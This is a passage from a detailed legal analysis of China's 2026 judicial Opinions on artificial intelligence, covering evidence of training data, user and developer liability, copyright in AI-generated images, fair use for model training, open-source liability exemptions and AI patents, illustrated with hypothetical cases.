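Developers can object that this evidence is among the most valuable things they own. A competitor could learn a great deal from a company's list of data sources, the proportions in which it mixes them and how it filters out bad data. Some copyright owners are also competitors, so a video platform might sue over one cartoon partly to find out how a rival trained its model.

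Developers may also worry about claims from other illustrators. A dataset with forty pages of Luo's work probably contains pages by thousands of others, who could use the same evidence if they learned of it.

Chinese courts can already protect confidential evidence. The Civil Procedure Law forbids parties to present evidence containing trade secrets in open court. A 2020 judicial interpretation on evidence in intellectual property cases also lets judges limit who sees confidential material, require those people to sign a confidentiality undertaking and forbid them to use the material outside the lawsuit. In Luo's case, the judge could let her lawyer and an independent expert see the results but exclude her publisher's technical staff.

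A narrower request would often be even better. Luo needs to know whether her fox was in the data, but not how the developer chose its other ten million pictures. One of the court's technical investigators could watch the developer search its dataset for her books and report any matches. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on computers OpenAI supplied, so the company did not have to hand over the whole collection.

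Even with these measures, an expert cannot forget a useful training method, and a leaked secret is hard to recover. Supervised searches also take time and may cost more than Luo can afford for a claim worth 30,000 yuan. Still, confidentiality justifies controlling who sees the evidence, but the developer should have to produce it. Otherwise, a developer could win by calling its data secret, and owners would be no better off than before Article 12.

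### When the user is liable

Liu reports a separate rule for users. A user infringes if three conditions are met:

1. The user knew of the earlier work or should have known of it.
2. The user generated something substantially similar with AI.
3. No exception, such as fair use, applies.

The people who trained the Ultraman add-ons clearly met the first two conditions. They chose the pictures because they showed Ultraman, and wanted a model that would reproduce him. The exception might have covered some of them but not others. The Copyright Law allows people to use a published work for their own study, research or enjoyment, so a fan who makes an Ultraman wallpaper for his own phone has a good defence. He would lose that defence if he uploaded an Ultraman add-on to a public platform for thousands of strangers to use.

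Luo's fox is a harder case because most people have never heard of it. Suppose Peng, a tea shop owner in Changsha, asks the image generator for "a cute fox in a raincoat" and prints the result on 10,000 cups without knowing about Luo's books. Whether he should have known about them might depend on how easily he could have found them. If a simple image search would have brought up her covers, a judge could expect Peng to run one before placing such a large order. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of a child making a birthday card.

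Once Luo sends Peng a letter with her book, he knows about the earlier work, so ignorance is no longer a defence if he goes on printing cups with new AI versions of the fox. It is less clear whether he can keep selling the cups already in his shop. Li's rule covers when a user infringes, but it does not establish that a user who could not have known is always free to keep selling. Luo could still ask the court to stop the sales, even if Peng owed her no damages for the first batch.

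Peng might also blame the AI's developer. He chose a fox and a raincoat, but the model added the details that made the picture resemble Luo's. The factors in Article 12 would therefore support putting more of the responsibility on the developer. They would support putting more of it on Peng if he had photographed a page from Luo's book and asked the system to copy it.

### Counterfeits, fake reviews and false advertising

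Article 12 also covers businesses that use AI to compete unfairly. People's Court Daily lists counterfeiting, false advertising, and faking traffic or orders. According to Beijing Youth Daily, Li's examples include invented praise and popular-science videos with swapped faces, and he said such conduct can amount to passing off or false advertising. If Peng filled his shop's page with 500 AI-written reviews from invented customers, a rival tea shop could sue him under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law without owning any copyright. The rival would have to show that the reviews were false and that Peng was responsible for them. Peng's customers could not use that law, because it gives the right to sue to competing businesses. They would need a consumer claim like the one over the fake newsreader.

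## The two copyright questions the court left open

The Opinions leave two copyright questions open. The first is whether Chinese copyright law protects a picture that an AI system generated. Suppose the fox on Peng's cups had resembled nobody's work, and a rival tea shop copied it. Peng could sue the rival for copyright infringement only if the picture was protected. The second question is whether training a model on copyrighted work is itself infringement. If a developer had trained a model on Luo's picture books, but the model had never produced anything like them, she would have a claim only if the training infringed her copyright.

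### Why the court said nothing

According to Beijing Youth Daily, Li Jian told the September press conference that the court would make no rule on either question for now because views had differed widely during drafting. People's Court Daily reports that the drafters first want to gain experience through reference cases and answers to judges.

In their own article, which Yicai summarises, the drafters write that under Article 3 of the Copyright Law, a work must be a human creation, be original and take some form of expression. They found scholars and judges far from agreement on whether AI output can meet these conditions, and said that no country had yet legislated on the point. That is not quite right, because a British statute of 1988 gave copyright to computer-generated works with no human author, and Hong Kong has a similar rule.

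Opponents of an exception for training argued, in part, that existing Chinese law does not allow one. If they are right, the court had few good options. A policy document cannot add an exception to a statute, but a strict reading of the statute could have made most Chinese model developers infringers.

The court will probably address the two questions eventually. Its release cites a recent State Council plan on intellectual property that calls for better rules on protecting AI output. Fang lists the two questions first among the things the Opinions still need to improve.

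### The portrait that won protection

On 24 February 2023 someone surnamed Li used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman in evening light. Li chose the model, wrote prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, and set the parameters. Two days later Li posted the result on the social media app Xiaohongshu. On 2 March a blogger surnamed Liu used it to illustrate an article, with Li's watermark cut off.

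Li sued, and the Beijing Internet Court had to decide whether the picture was a work under the Copyright Law. According to the court's collection of typical cases, the judges found that Li had put in intellectual effort from the first idea to the final choice of image. They considered the picture original because it differed recognisably from earlier works and Li's selections and corrections showed personal taste and judgment. The model could not be the author because the law allows only people and organisations to be authors, so the author was Li. Liu had to apologise and pay damages, which press reports at the time put at 500 yuan (about $70). Neither side appealed.

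In a court demonstration, changing a few prompts or parameters produced a different picture. This suggests that Li's choices affected the result, though it does not show that Li could foresee it. Critics of the ruling think copyright should require something closer to that foresight.

### Why later claimants lost

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, describe how the courts became stricter. Courts in Changshu and Wuhan at first followed the Beijing ruling, but claimants began to lose in April 2025.

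| Court | What the claimant could show | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Internet Court, 2023 | Prompts, settings and the final choice of image | Yes |
| Changshu and Wuhan, cases filed in 2024 | Repeated changes to prompts and parameters, and choices between images | Yes |
| Zhangjiagang, April 2025 | No adequate record of the creative process | No |
| Beijing Internet Court, September 2025 | Incomplete generation records | No |
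| Huangpu district, Shanghai, November 2025 | An unstructured list of prompts | No |
| Guangzhou Internet Court, June 2026 | Registration, a purchase contract and screenshots | No |

The Zhangjiagang court required the claimant to prove individual aesthetic choices and a real creative contribution through complete records of how the image was made. The Suzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling. Li and colleagues report that a claim is also weaker if the claimant cannot produce the same image again from the same prompts.

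The reproduction test is a poor measure of creativity. Stable Diffusion starts each picture from random noise, and a user who notes the number that sets this noise can usually recreate the picture exactly. Many commercial chatbots don't show users that number, so two people could make equally creative choices and only the one whose software shows it would pass.

The two Beijing rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, since Li could show how the portrait came about and the claimant in 2025 could not. The Shanghai ruling is harder to reconcile with them because the Huangpu court held that list-like prompts are only ideas, which copyright does not protect. Users of Stable Diffusion often write their prompts as lists of keywords, so a judge who took this approach in 2023 might well have rejected Li's claim.

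The Guangzhou case shows that the stricter approach can also hurt people who never claimed to have used AI. According to Merits & Tree, a claimant surnamed Shi had bought the copyright in a Dragon Boat Festival illustration from an artist surnamed Cui, and sued a college for using the picture in a WeChat article. The college ran the picture through an AI-detection service several times and got a 99.65 per cent probability that AI had made it. It also pointed to hands with extra or missing fingers.

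Shi produced a copyright registration certificate, the contract, payment records, evidence of first publication and screenshots of the illustration's layers. The court said these proved that the illustration had been published, registered and sold, but not how it had been drawn. The screenshots did not show sketches, line work or colouring in progress. The court summoned Cui, who did not appear, and Shi could not reach Cui.

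The judges gave the detection report only limited weight and required other evidence to support it. Shi lost because, once the college had raised a serious doubt, Shi had to show that a human had created the picture and could not. The judges did not have to find that AI had made it.

This is harsh on buyers, who seldom see the artist make the work. It also makes a registration certificate less useful in court, even as the government encourages more registration. CADE's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026) reports an official target of 9.5 million registered works a year by 2030, up from 7.49 million in 2025.

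### What Peng would need to prove

Peng typed "a cute fox in a raincoat" and printed the result. Under the recent rulings, he would almost certainly lose to the rival tea shop, because everything distinctive about the fox came from the model.

Suppose instead that he generated sixty foxes over a week, combined two of them, redrew the lantern by hand and changed the colours. He would have a fair chance if he had kept the kinds of records that Merits & Tree recommend:

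- the prompts and the pictures each one produced
- the software's operation log
- the source files, with their layers and the changes made to them
- dated versions of the picture, including the ones he rejected
- the origin of any other material he added

These records should show why the final picture looks as it does. If he made sixty near-identical attempts and picked one at random, the records would be evidence of patience more than creativity. His claim would be strongest for the lantern, which he drew himself.

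Peng has other ways to protect the fox. He could register it as a trade mark. If customers already associate it with his shop, he could also sue the rival for passing off its tea as his. He would not have to prove who or what drew the fox, but neither route would stop a stranger from using it on a birthday card. Anyone who buys a picture should ask the artist for working files and a promise to give evidence in any dispute. Shi's contract apparently secured neither.

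### Should a prompt be enough?

The best argument for protecting AI pictures is that copyright already protects people who use machines. A photographer chooses the subject, the light and the moment for a portrait but does not draw the face. Li made comparable choices with words and settings. Refusing protection would also encourage people to hide their use of AI, because a picture would sell for more if the buyer thought a person had drawn it.

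Wan Yong and Li Yalan, of Renmin University, argue against protecting pictures that people make with prompts alone. They think copyright law only needs to let the AI industry run normally. Extra incentives for AI output would be hard to justify when other industries do without them, and could discourage people who create in the traditional way. They also argue that AI weakens the direct causal link between a person's actions and the resulting picture. A long prompt does not necessarily restore that link, because the model can still determine most of the picture.

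Wan and Li's argument is the stronger one when a user types one line. A camera records the face in front of it, whereas Peng's model generated the fox's face. Their argument is weaker when someone spends days correcting and repainting the output, and the courts are right to treat that person differently.

Asking for records is a sensible way to tell such people apart, but it favors users who save every file. An illustrator who worked just as hard but deleted the files gets nothing. Dishonest claimants can also ask an AI tool to make convincing early sketches.

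### What Chinese law says about fair use

Article 24 of the Copyright Law allows certain uses of a work without permission or payment. Under what lawyers call the three-step test, the use must be on the article's list, must not interfere with the normal use of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's lawful interests.

Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin, of the law firm Jincheng Tongda, wrote in November 2026 that model training fails at the first step because it is not on the list of exceptions. The exception for personal study does not fit a company building a commercial product. Other statutes and administrative regulations can add to the list, but none has yet added training. If the developer obtained the works illegally, Cai and Qiu would treat the training as infringement without further analysis.

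Developers can cite a 2011 Supreme People's Court document on culture and intellectual property. It lets judges find fair use in special cases where technological innovation or commercial development really needs it. Judges should consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, much the same factors that American courts use.

Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the 2011 document lets courts approve uses that are not on the list. Some think it does, while others think it only helps judges apply the list, so an unlisted use is still not allowed. The stricter reading seems safer because the 2011 document, like the Opinions, is a policy document. Cai and Qiu note that a court drew on these factors in a writer's lawsuit against Google over its book-scanning project. Google still lost over its complete copy of the writer's book, so a developer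 that copies millions of whole books may also lose.

### How the training cases stand

Courts have avoided holding that training infringes copyright. In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, where users trained small add-ons to reproduce the superhero, the trial court said that training can be fair use. The judges reasoned that a model generally uses works to learn their ideas, style and patterns, keeps them only temporarily and does not show them to the public. They would decide differently if there were evidence that the training was meant to use a work's original expression, interfered with the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner.

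This passage carries less authority than it seems to. The judges wrote it while explaining why the platform did not have to delete everything related to Ultraman, and the purpose of the add-ons in that case was to copy his appearance. The owner appealed only on other points, so the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court expressly declined to review the reasoning. Li and colleagues include fair use for transformative training among the principles that Chinese courts have established, but one trial court's remarks are weak support for that claim.

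The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court took a different approach on 29 April 2026. A user had trained two add-ons on more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and then published and sold the add-ons. The court upheld the trial court's ruling that the user was liable and the platform was not.

The appeal judges described the right of reproduction as the right to control the re-presentation of a work. In their view, the training infringed that right only when an add-on generated a picture substantially similar to the original. The add-on stored a statistical compression of what it had learned rather than an encoded copy of each picture, and would not necessarily reproduce any of them.

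That is a reasonable description of the finished add-on, but it leaves out an earlier step. Developers first copy works into a dataset, as Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin explain in a 2025 article. Anyone with access can open those files and look at the pictures. Han Kun advised in April 2026 that loading and storing works on a server for training could very well count as reproduction. If the Shanghai reasoning covers only the model, a developer who wins on that issue could still lose over the dataset.

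Neither ruling decides Luo's case. In both, users supplied the pictures and the add-ons produced recognisable copies. Cai and Qiu conclude that existing rulings do not settle what happens when a developer trains on lawfully obtained works and the output resembles none of them. One lawsuit raised training more directly. Four illustrators sued the company behind Xiaohongshu over its image generator, and the Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024, according to press reports at the time.

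### The August amendment

The Supreme People's Court had a chance to address training in August 2026, when it amended its judicial interpretation on copyright disputes. Judges can cite that interpretation as the basis for a decision. The changes took effect on 1 September, six days before the court issued the Opinions.

LexisNexis' *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026) says the amendment's main changes are to clarify when a work has become available to the public, refine the rules on fair use and define the licence that lets newspapers and magazines reprint each other's articles. The fair-use rule for art in public places now covers indoor art as well as outdoor art. People who photograph or paint such art may make reasonable further use of their pictures, but need permission to display or distribute them in the same way as the original.

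The reprint licence now covers a newspaper's digital edition if its content and layout match the print version. Reprinting between print media and websites, or between two online platforms, requires permission and payment (Cao, 2026, *SPC bolsters copyright protections*). A lawyer told Cao that the change should help courts decide web-scraping cases more consistently.

Neither account mentions a rule on AI training, though the Opinions will probably have some effect on developers. A company that republishes scraped news articles in its chatbot cannot rely on the newspapers' reprint licence. A developer that trains on photographs of public sculptures, however, could argue that this is a reasonable further use. That argument is untested and would cover only a tiny part of the data needed to train an image model.

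### Pay first, or make an exception?

One Chinese publisher has started printing a notice in some of its books forbidding AI training. An editor told Workers' Daily that such a notice could hardly prevent training but at least made the publisher's position clear. Its legal effect is doubtful, because the publisher does not need it if training requires permission, and it may not stop training that is fair use. Article 6 of the Opinions gives people a right to refuse training on their public personal information, but authors have no matching rule for their books.

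In May 2026, 22 publishing and media organisations called for "authorisation first, use afterwards". Their case is strongest for carefully edited books. Publishers pay to have a text checked several times, which helps make it good training material, and some now train their own specialised models on their books. A developer that takes the same text without paying competes with the business that paid to produce it. The drafters also heard that models can reproduce works from their training data or generate substitutes for them.

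Developers answer that they cannot find and pay millions of scattered copyright owners. Zhang Hongbo, who heads the China Written Works Copyright Society, proposes blanket licences through collecting societies. Li Zonghui likewise suggests that developers sign contracts with the societies for writing, music and video, and that they use openly licensed material where possible. He cites a marketplace that Microsoft launched in February 2026, where AI companies can buy access to publishers' content. STAR Market Daily reports that Apple planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on news, with payments based on use.

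These deals make it hard to argue that licensing is impossible. But they work best for large publishers with clear rights and a legal department, and Apple can afford them more easily than a start-up can. A collecting society may have no authority to license Luo's pictures if she is not a member, and it may have little idea what share of the fee she should receive.

Supporters of an exception compare training with human learning. They told the drafters that training does not affect the normal use of works and usually does not reproduce them. Liu Yunkai similarly argues that training does not damage the value of works or their owners' lawful interests. The comparison with learning is imperfect, since a student who reads a novel has normally bought or borrowed it and cannot then write stories as fast as a model can.

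Liu Xiaochun, arguing on more practical grounds, told Workers' Daily that checking rights in every training work would be especially expensive for small companies, and that infringing output is easier to see and measure. She would therefore regulate output first, and amend the Copyright Law or its implementing regulations to allow use that serves only training and does not exploit particular works. Her approach would help Luo if a model copied her fox, but not if cheap AI-generated picture books that looked nothing like hers flooded the market.

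Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin offer a better compromise. To decide whether training is fair, they would consider what the model is for, whether its developer prevents infringing output, the type and quality of the works, and the stage of training. They reject the idea that the technology alone makes training fair. A research model that sorts pictures by subject would qualify more easily than a commercial generator of children's books. This flexibility would leave developers with less certainty. There is much less disagreement about pirated copies, and in May 2026 four government departments made the copyright problems of training data a focus of their annual campaign against online piracy.

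### The position in the United States and Europe

American judges decide training cases under an open-ended fair use test rather than a fixed list like China's. "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries from its rival Westlaw, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. The US Copyright Office is stricter about AI output than the Beijing court was in 2023, because it does not accept prompts alone as authorship. The EU lets companies mine lawfully accessible works for data, even commercially, unless the owner has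 reserved the right. Its AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to respect those reservations and publish a summary of their training content. Ma Yide and Wang Ting think China could learn from these duties, since its own transparency rules lack detail.

### Who gains while the questions stay open

Sun thinks the court left these gaps deliberately, alongside its firmer rules. Past rulings on AI pictures give this view some support. If the Supreme People's Court had made the 2023 Beijing ruling a national rule, later courts would have had less freedom to ask for better proof. They have moved in roughly the same direction without a rule, although the Shanghai decision on list-like prompts shows that they still disagree about what counts as expression.

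In the meantime, a studio that makes short dramas with AI cannot be sure what it owns, and a company that buys illustrations has to investigate how the artist worked. Small creators are likely to suffer most, because they rarely keep records that a lawyer would consider complete.

The delay in settling the training question favours developers. They can keep training while copyright owners struggle to find out whose works were used, and both courts that have discussed the issue gave reasons that developers can use. Developers still face some risk, since a later ruling could apply Article 24 literally to models already in use. Jiang Jinhan, writing in Caixin, predicts that AI copyright disputes will ultimately depend more on precise evidence than on rewriting the law. That fits the cases about AI pictures, but even perfect training records cannot settle whether copying a book into a dataset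 is lawful.

The difference between the Hangzhou and Shanghai approaches could decide Luo's claim. Suppose she can prove that sales of her books fell by half after the image generator began selling children's stories, none of them similar to hers. In Hangzhou, she could argue that the training unreasonably harmed her interests and was therefore not fair use. Under the Shanghai reasoning, the judge might never consider her sales, because there was no reproduction without a similar picture.

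In October 2026, the Shanghai High People's Court held a symposium on training data and AI output with judges from Beijing, Guangdong and the Yangtze delta. People's Court Daily reported that participants called for more transparent and predictable rules.

The government may settle the training question before the courts do. On the day the court issued the Opinions, the National Copyright Administration published a five-year plan that proposes a fair-use system for AI training data, according to CADE. Article 24 accepts exceptions in administrative regulations, so the State Council could create one for training without waiting for the legislature to amend the Copyright Law. If it did, training would pass the first step of the test, and Luo's falling sales would become central to her case in Shanghai as well as in Hangzhou.

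## Responsibility for free and open-source AI software

The Opinions let courts reduce, and in some cases remove, the liability of people who publish open-source AI software. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download and run can't filter what users type into their own copies or take those copies back. Stable Diffusion, which Li used to make the portrait in the 2023 Beijing copyright case, is one such model.

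### Code, weights and licences

A developer can publish a model's code (written instructions that a programmer can read and change) without its weights (trained parameters), or the weights without the code. Google DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in May 2024 without publishing either. Scientists complained, and in November the company published the code for non-commercial use (Leslie, 2025, *Open-Source Artificial Intelligence*).

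An "open-source" model is usually one whose weights and related code are free to download and adapt. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *潮声丨开源，如何站上AI时代的C位？*, compare it to a restaurant that posts its recipes on the door. Most laboratories don't publish their training data, however, so a jar of the finished sauce might be a closer comparison.

A licence sets the terms of use. The MIT licence allows almost anything if users keep the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 is similar but adds permission to use the contributors' patents. Under the GPL (General Public License), anyone who distributes a modified program must make its source code available on the same terms.

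These terms affect a large industry in China. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the country leads in downloads of open models and in the number of models adapted from them. Alibaba's chairman said that month that the company had released more than 470 models, which had been downloaded 4 billion times and adapted into over 330,000 versions. Wu and colleagues also interviewed an engineer who had published 179 adapted models and a robotics start-up in Ningbo that uses open models to save money. A single harmful answer could involve the company that released a model, the engineer who adapted it and the start-up that built a product with it.

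### A free module and a copied fox

Suppose Deng, a programmer in Chengdu, writes a module that searches the web for pictures matching a prompt and passes them to an image generator as references. He publishes the code for free under the MIT licence. His notes explain what the module does and warn that it may fetch copyrighted works and photographs of real people, and has no filter for either.

A Hangzhou company builds the module into a poster service that costs 30 yuan a month. A café owner asks the service for "a fox for a rainy day" and gets a close copy of the fox from Luo's picture books. Luo loses a licensing deal worth 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) and sues all three.

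The company is the provider. It earned the fees, could have read Deng's warning and could have checked the pictures, so under Article 12 it should bear most or all of the loss. The café owner is liable only if he knew or should have known about Luo's books, which seems unlikely.

Deng can rely on the stronger exemption, which the lawyer You Yunting quotes in full. It has four conditions:

- The developer or provider supplies the software free and as open source.
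- It consists of "some code modules" needed to develop AI software.
- The developer or provider publicly explains its functions and safety risks.
- The infringement results from somebody else's use of the module.

Deng meets all four conditions, so the court may find that he owes nothing. The judge can refuse, because the rule uses the word "may". If the judge clears him and the company is bankrupt, Luo has nobody left to pay her.

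The disclaimer in the MIT licence wouldn't have protected Deng from Luo, because she never accepted the licence. The exemption therefore gives him protection he couldn't have written into the licence himself. Even without the exemption, he would have had a good defence, since Luo would have to prove fault to get damages and he had warned the company about this risk. For someone as careful as Deng, the main benefit of the exemption is that the result is predictable.

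Under the fourth condition, the exemption wouldn't apply if Deng had copied part of the module from a former employer's private code, because the infringement would then be his own.

### When a developer misses a condition

A developer who doesn't qualify can still ask for a partial reduction under the general rule at the start of the provision. People's Court Daily summarises the provision's approach as weighing the circumstances as a whole and granting exemption where appropriate.

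| | General rule | Stronger exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Open-source software involving AI | Code modules for AI development, supplied free |
| Test | The judge weighs the licence, its restrictions, safety measures and disclosure | The developer has explained the functions and safety risks |
| Result | An "appropriate" exemption | The judge may find no liability |

Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told Guangming Online that the factors help judges decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Zhao stressed that publishing software as open source does not excuse a developer from all responsibility.

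The provision does not rank licences. The MIT licence gives Deng almost no say in what others do with his code. If responsibility follows control, that supports a lighter duty for him than for a developer whose licence lets them approve each commercial customer.

Licence restrictions on use conflict with the free-software tradition, in which users may run a program for any purpose. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines such software by the freedom to run, copy, change and share it. You Yunting thinks licences should restrict high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving and military work. If Deng banned medical use, the ban might count in his favour with a Chinese judge, but many programmers might no longer consider the software free. He could put a clear warning in his notes instead. A judge should give him nearly as much credit for that, although only a ban would let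 him sue a company that ignored it.

Deng's safety measures could include testing the module on famous characters and giving people a way to report problems. Disclosure also counts, so a developer whose warning was incomplete may still get some reduction in responsibility.

### Four changes to Deng's case

Suppose first that Deng publishes only the MIT licence. He loses the stronger exemption, but Luo still has to prove that he was at fault. Several large developers may be in the same position. You Yunting read the licences of four Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found disclaimers of liability but no account of what the models were for or what could go wrong. He argues that disclaiming responsibility for a risk does not amount to disclosing it, and suggests that developers kept the terms short partly so that customers' lawyers would approve them quickly.

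That distinction is right, but a judge should look beyond the licence, because the provision requires a public explanation without specifying where it must appear. Developers often describe a model's uses and limits on its download page or in a technical report, and a clear warning there should count. A vague sentence such as "AI may make mistakes" shouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't have told the Hangzhou company that the module fetches other people's pictures.

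Suppose Deng's firm gives the code away but charges customers to run it on the firm's servers. According to Yicai, the drafters justify the exemption by saying that developers who give software away don't profit from licensing and usually can't control later use. Both reasons still apply when a stranger downloads the code, but not when customers use the hosted version, because the firm earns a fee and can switch the module off. The firm should be responsible for that version like any other provider.

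A court would find it harder to decide whether hosting income also affects the free download. The drafters mention profit from licensing, so a literal reading favours Deng's firm, even if the free code is how it finds its customers. "Free" in the Opinions (*mianfei*) means free of charge, whereas the GNU Project uses the word to mean liberty and allows people to sell copies. A programmer who sold GPL software for 50 yuan would be distributing free software in the GNU sense, but would have to rely on the general rule in a Chinese court.

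In the third variation, Deng's module skips pictures marked as copyrighted, and a programmer named Fan publishes a version that doesn't. Deng's notes describe his own version, so he has an even better defence if the company uses Fan's. Fan is a "subsequent developer", and the general rule also covers his liability. Fan could claim the stronger exemption for his version if he gave it away and explained what he had removed.

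Disclosure isn't always enough for an exemption. Even if the people who trained the Ultraman add-ons in the Hangzhou case had offered them free and accurately disclosed that the add-ons generated images of Ultraman, a judge should still refuse an exemption, because copying the character was the purpose of the add-ons, not a risk of using them.

Finally, suppose Deng licenses his module under the GPL and the company distributes a modified version without the source code. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court decided a similar dispute in 2021 over VirtualApp, a program that lets one phone app run inside another. According to press reports at the time, the court treated the GPL as a contract that ended when the defendant failed to publish its source code, so the defendant's use after that infringed copyright. The court awarded the developer 500,000 yuan.

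Deng could therefore sue the company, but its breach wouldn't make him liable to Luo. The breach also wouldn't add to Luo's own claim, because publishing the source code would not have stopped the service from copying her fox. *开源大模型使用端的知识产权风险及合规对策* (Han and Ding, 2026) lists a poor understanding of licence terms among the risks for businesses that use open models.

### Whether a model is a "code module"

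Deng's module is plainly code, but it is much less clear whether the stronger exemption covers the weights of a model like Qwen. You Yunting assumes it does, since he checks whether the licences of whole models meet its terms.

The wording, however, suggests that the provision does not cover model weights. Weights are numbers, whereas China's regulations on software protection define a program as a sequence of coded instructions. "Some code modules" needed for development also suggests components rather than a finished model. The drafters could have written "large models", as they did in Article 2 of the Opinions, where they tell judges to distinguish open-source from closed ones.

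The argument for including weights is that most people now mean weights when they say "open-source AI". Yicai lists base models first among the open-source resources that AI developers depend on, ahead of training tools and data-processing software. An exemption that covered scripts but not the models they run would miss much of open-source AI.

The narrower reading fits the wording better. It would leave weights under the general rule, where a judge could still reduce the developer's liability after considering its testing and warnings. If a release contained both code and weights, each would need to be treated separately. The developer could claim the stronger exemption if a fault in the loading code exposed users' files, but not if the weights reproduced Luo's fox. No court has tested this reading in a reported ruling.

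### Copyright claims and other kinds of harm

Suppose Deng's module also fetches a photograph of a nurse, the service puts her recognisable face on an advertisement, and she sues over the use of her likeness. Deng can use the exemption against her only if it covers more than intellectual property claims.

The text does not settle whether the open-source exemption covers claims over a person's likeness. Its position among the articles on intellectual property suggests that it does not, and Sun describes it as an intellectual property measure. Likeness belongs to the part on civil wrongs, which has its own rules. But the provision refers to "tort liability" without limiting it to copyright or patents, and a duty to explain "safety risks" would be an odd condition if the drafters had only copying in mind.

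The scope of the exemption matters less for most claims, because they require proof of fault. The nurse, for example, has to prove that Deng was at fault to get damages, and his warning about photographs of real people is good evidence that he took care. The scope would matter more if a statute imposed liability without fault, as one does for defective products. But a policy document can't override such a statute, so a manufacturer that built free code into a hospital robot could not use the exemption to avoid paying an injured patient.

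### Should a gift reduce liability?

Shen Weixing defended the exemption on CCTV News with the drafters' two reasons, that the software is free and that its developer cannot control what happens afterward. Cheng Zijiao adds that strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies. That is probably true, but the likely alternative to the exemption was the ordinary fault rule, not strict liability. Under the fault rule, a volunteer who took reasonable care wouldn't have to pay damages.

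Fu, Jia and Peng (2026) argue in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* that open-sourcing AI creates no "incremental risk", meaning danger beyond what would exist anyway. This is persuasive for Deng's module, which a competent programmer could rewrite in a few days, but less so for a powerful model that only a few laboratories can build. A company with a closed model can block a prompt after a complaint, but people who have downloaded an open model can remove its safeguards and ignore later corrections.

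The law professor Bryan Choi (2026) rejects special treatment altogether in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*. Choi compares it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits over the harm they caused. Choi accepts that donated code brings large public benefits but sees no reason to excuse donors from taking due care.

The Chinese exemption partly answers this objection, because a developer has to disclose the risks to qualify. But a warning sometimes protects people less well than a repair would. If Deng could have added a filter in an hour and chose to write a warning instead, he might be held responsible under an ordinary fault test. The word "may" gives judges discretion to reach the same result, and they should probably do so when the danger is serious and the repair is easy.

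Loss of control is a reason not to blame Deng for what the Hangzhou company did, but it also gives developers more reason to test their weights before release, since they can never recall them. The case for leniency is weakest for large companies that use free models to attract paying customers. Extending the stronger exemption to their models would also work against the judicial committee's aim of restraining the profit motive.

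### The European rule on free software

Kazeeva (2026) explains in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that the EU separates liability from its AI Act, which sets duties for developers and deployers according to the risk their systems pose. The revised Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion doesn't require developers to disclose risks, and it isn't limited to code modules. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does asking for personal data in return, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

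Suppose Deng wrote a free module that helps hospital robots recognise people, and a robot using it injured a patient in Munich. If he had published it as a hobby, the patient could not sue him under the directive. The robot's manufacturer would be liable without proof of fault, even if the defect was in Deng's code, because it built that code into a product and sold it. The patient could still sue Deng under German law, but would have to prove that he was careless. In China the manufacturer would also be liable without proof of fault. If the exemption covers physical injury, however, a Chinese court could reject the claim against Deng even if a simple test would have revealed the defect.

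## AI inventions, technology contracts and rights in models and data

Deng gave his module away, but a company that has spent millions on a model, or on something it invented with one, usually wants to keep rivals from using it. The rest of the third part of the Opinions covers the patents, contracts and data rules such a company would rely on.

### When an AI invention can get a patent

A Chinese invention patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention for 20 years from the application date. In return, the owner has to publish how it works. According to People's Court Daily, an AI-related invention counts as patentable subject matter if it uses technical means that follow natural laws, solves a technical problem, and achieves a technical effect that also follows natural laws. Patent examiners already use much the same test, so the main effect of the provision is that judges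 reviewing their decisions should apply this test to AI too.

Suppose a factory installs a sensor on a motor and trains a neural network to recognise the vibration of a worn bearing. The technical problem is finding the wear without taking the motor apart, and the effect is stopping the motor before the bearing breaks. Wear changes vibration for physical reasons, so this invention passes.

The same network trained on share prices would fail, because no natural law links past and future prices. Any connection between them comes from economic behaviour. The patent office's examination guidelines use a very similar example, a neural network that predicts the price of a financial product from its past prices.

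An improvement to AI itself, such as a new way of training models, is only mathematics and not eligible for a patent if it could run on any data for any purpose. But it can be eligible if it makes the computer work better, for example by using less memory.

An invention that passes must still be new and inventive. In another example from the guidelines, someone counts ships in photographs with a method already known for counting fruit on trees. Changing the pictures and retraining the model isn't inventive.

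The current guidelines took effect on 1 January 2026. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that their new chapter on AI and big data requires applicants to disclose the model's architecture and training procedure. The chapter also rules out data collection, labelling and recommendation algorithms that break the law or offend social ethics. The disclosure duty makes patents less attractive to AI companies, because a rival can read the application and may be tempted to use what it learns. The owner would then have to prove what the rival was running on its servers.

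### The chemist and the model's list

Under the Opinions, a person who used AI counts as the inventor only if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features, meaning those that set it apart from what existed before. China's patent regulations already apply this test to every inventor, and exclude people who only organised the work, supplied equipment or helped with routine tasks.

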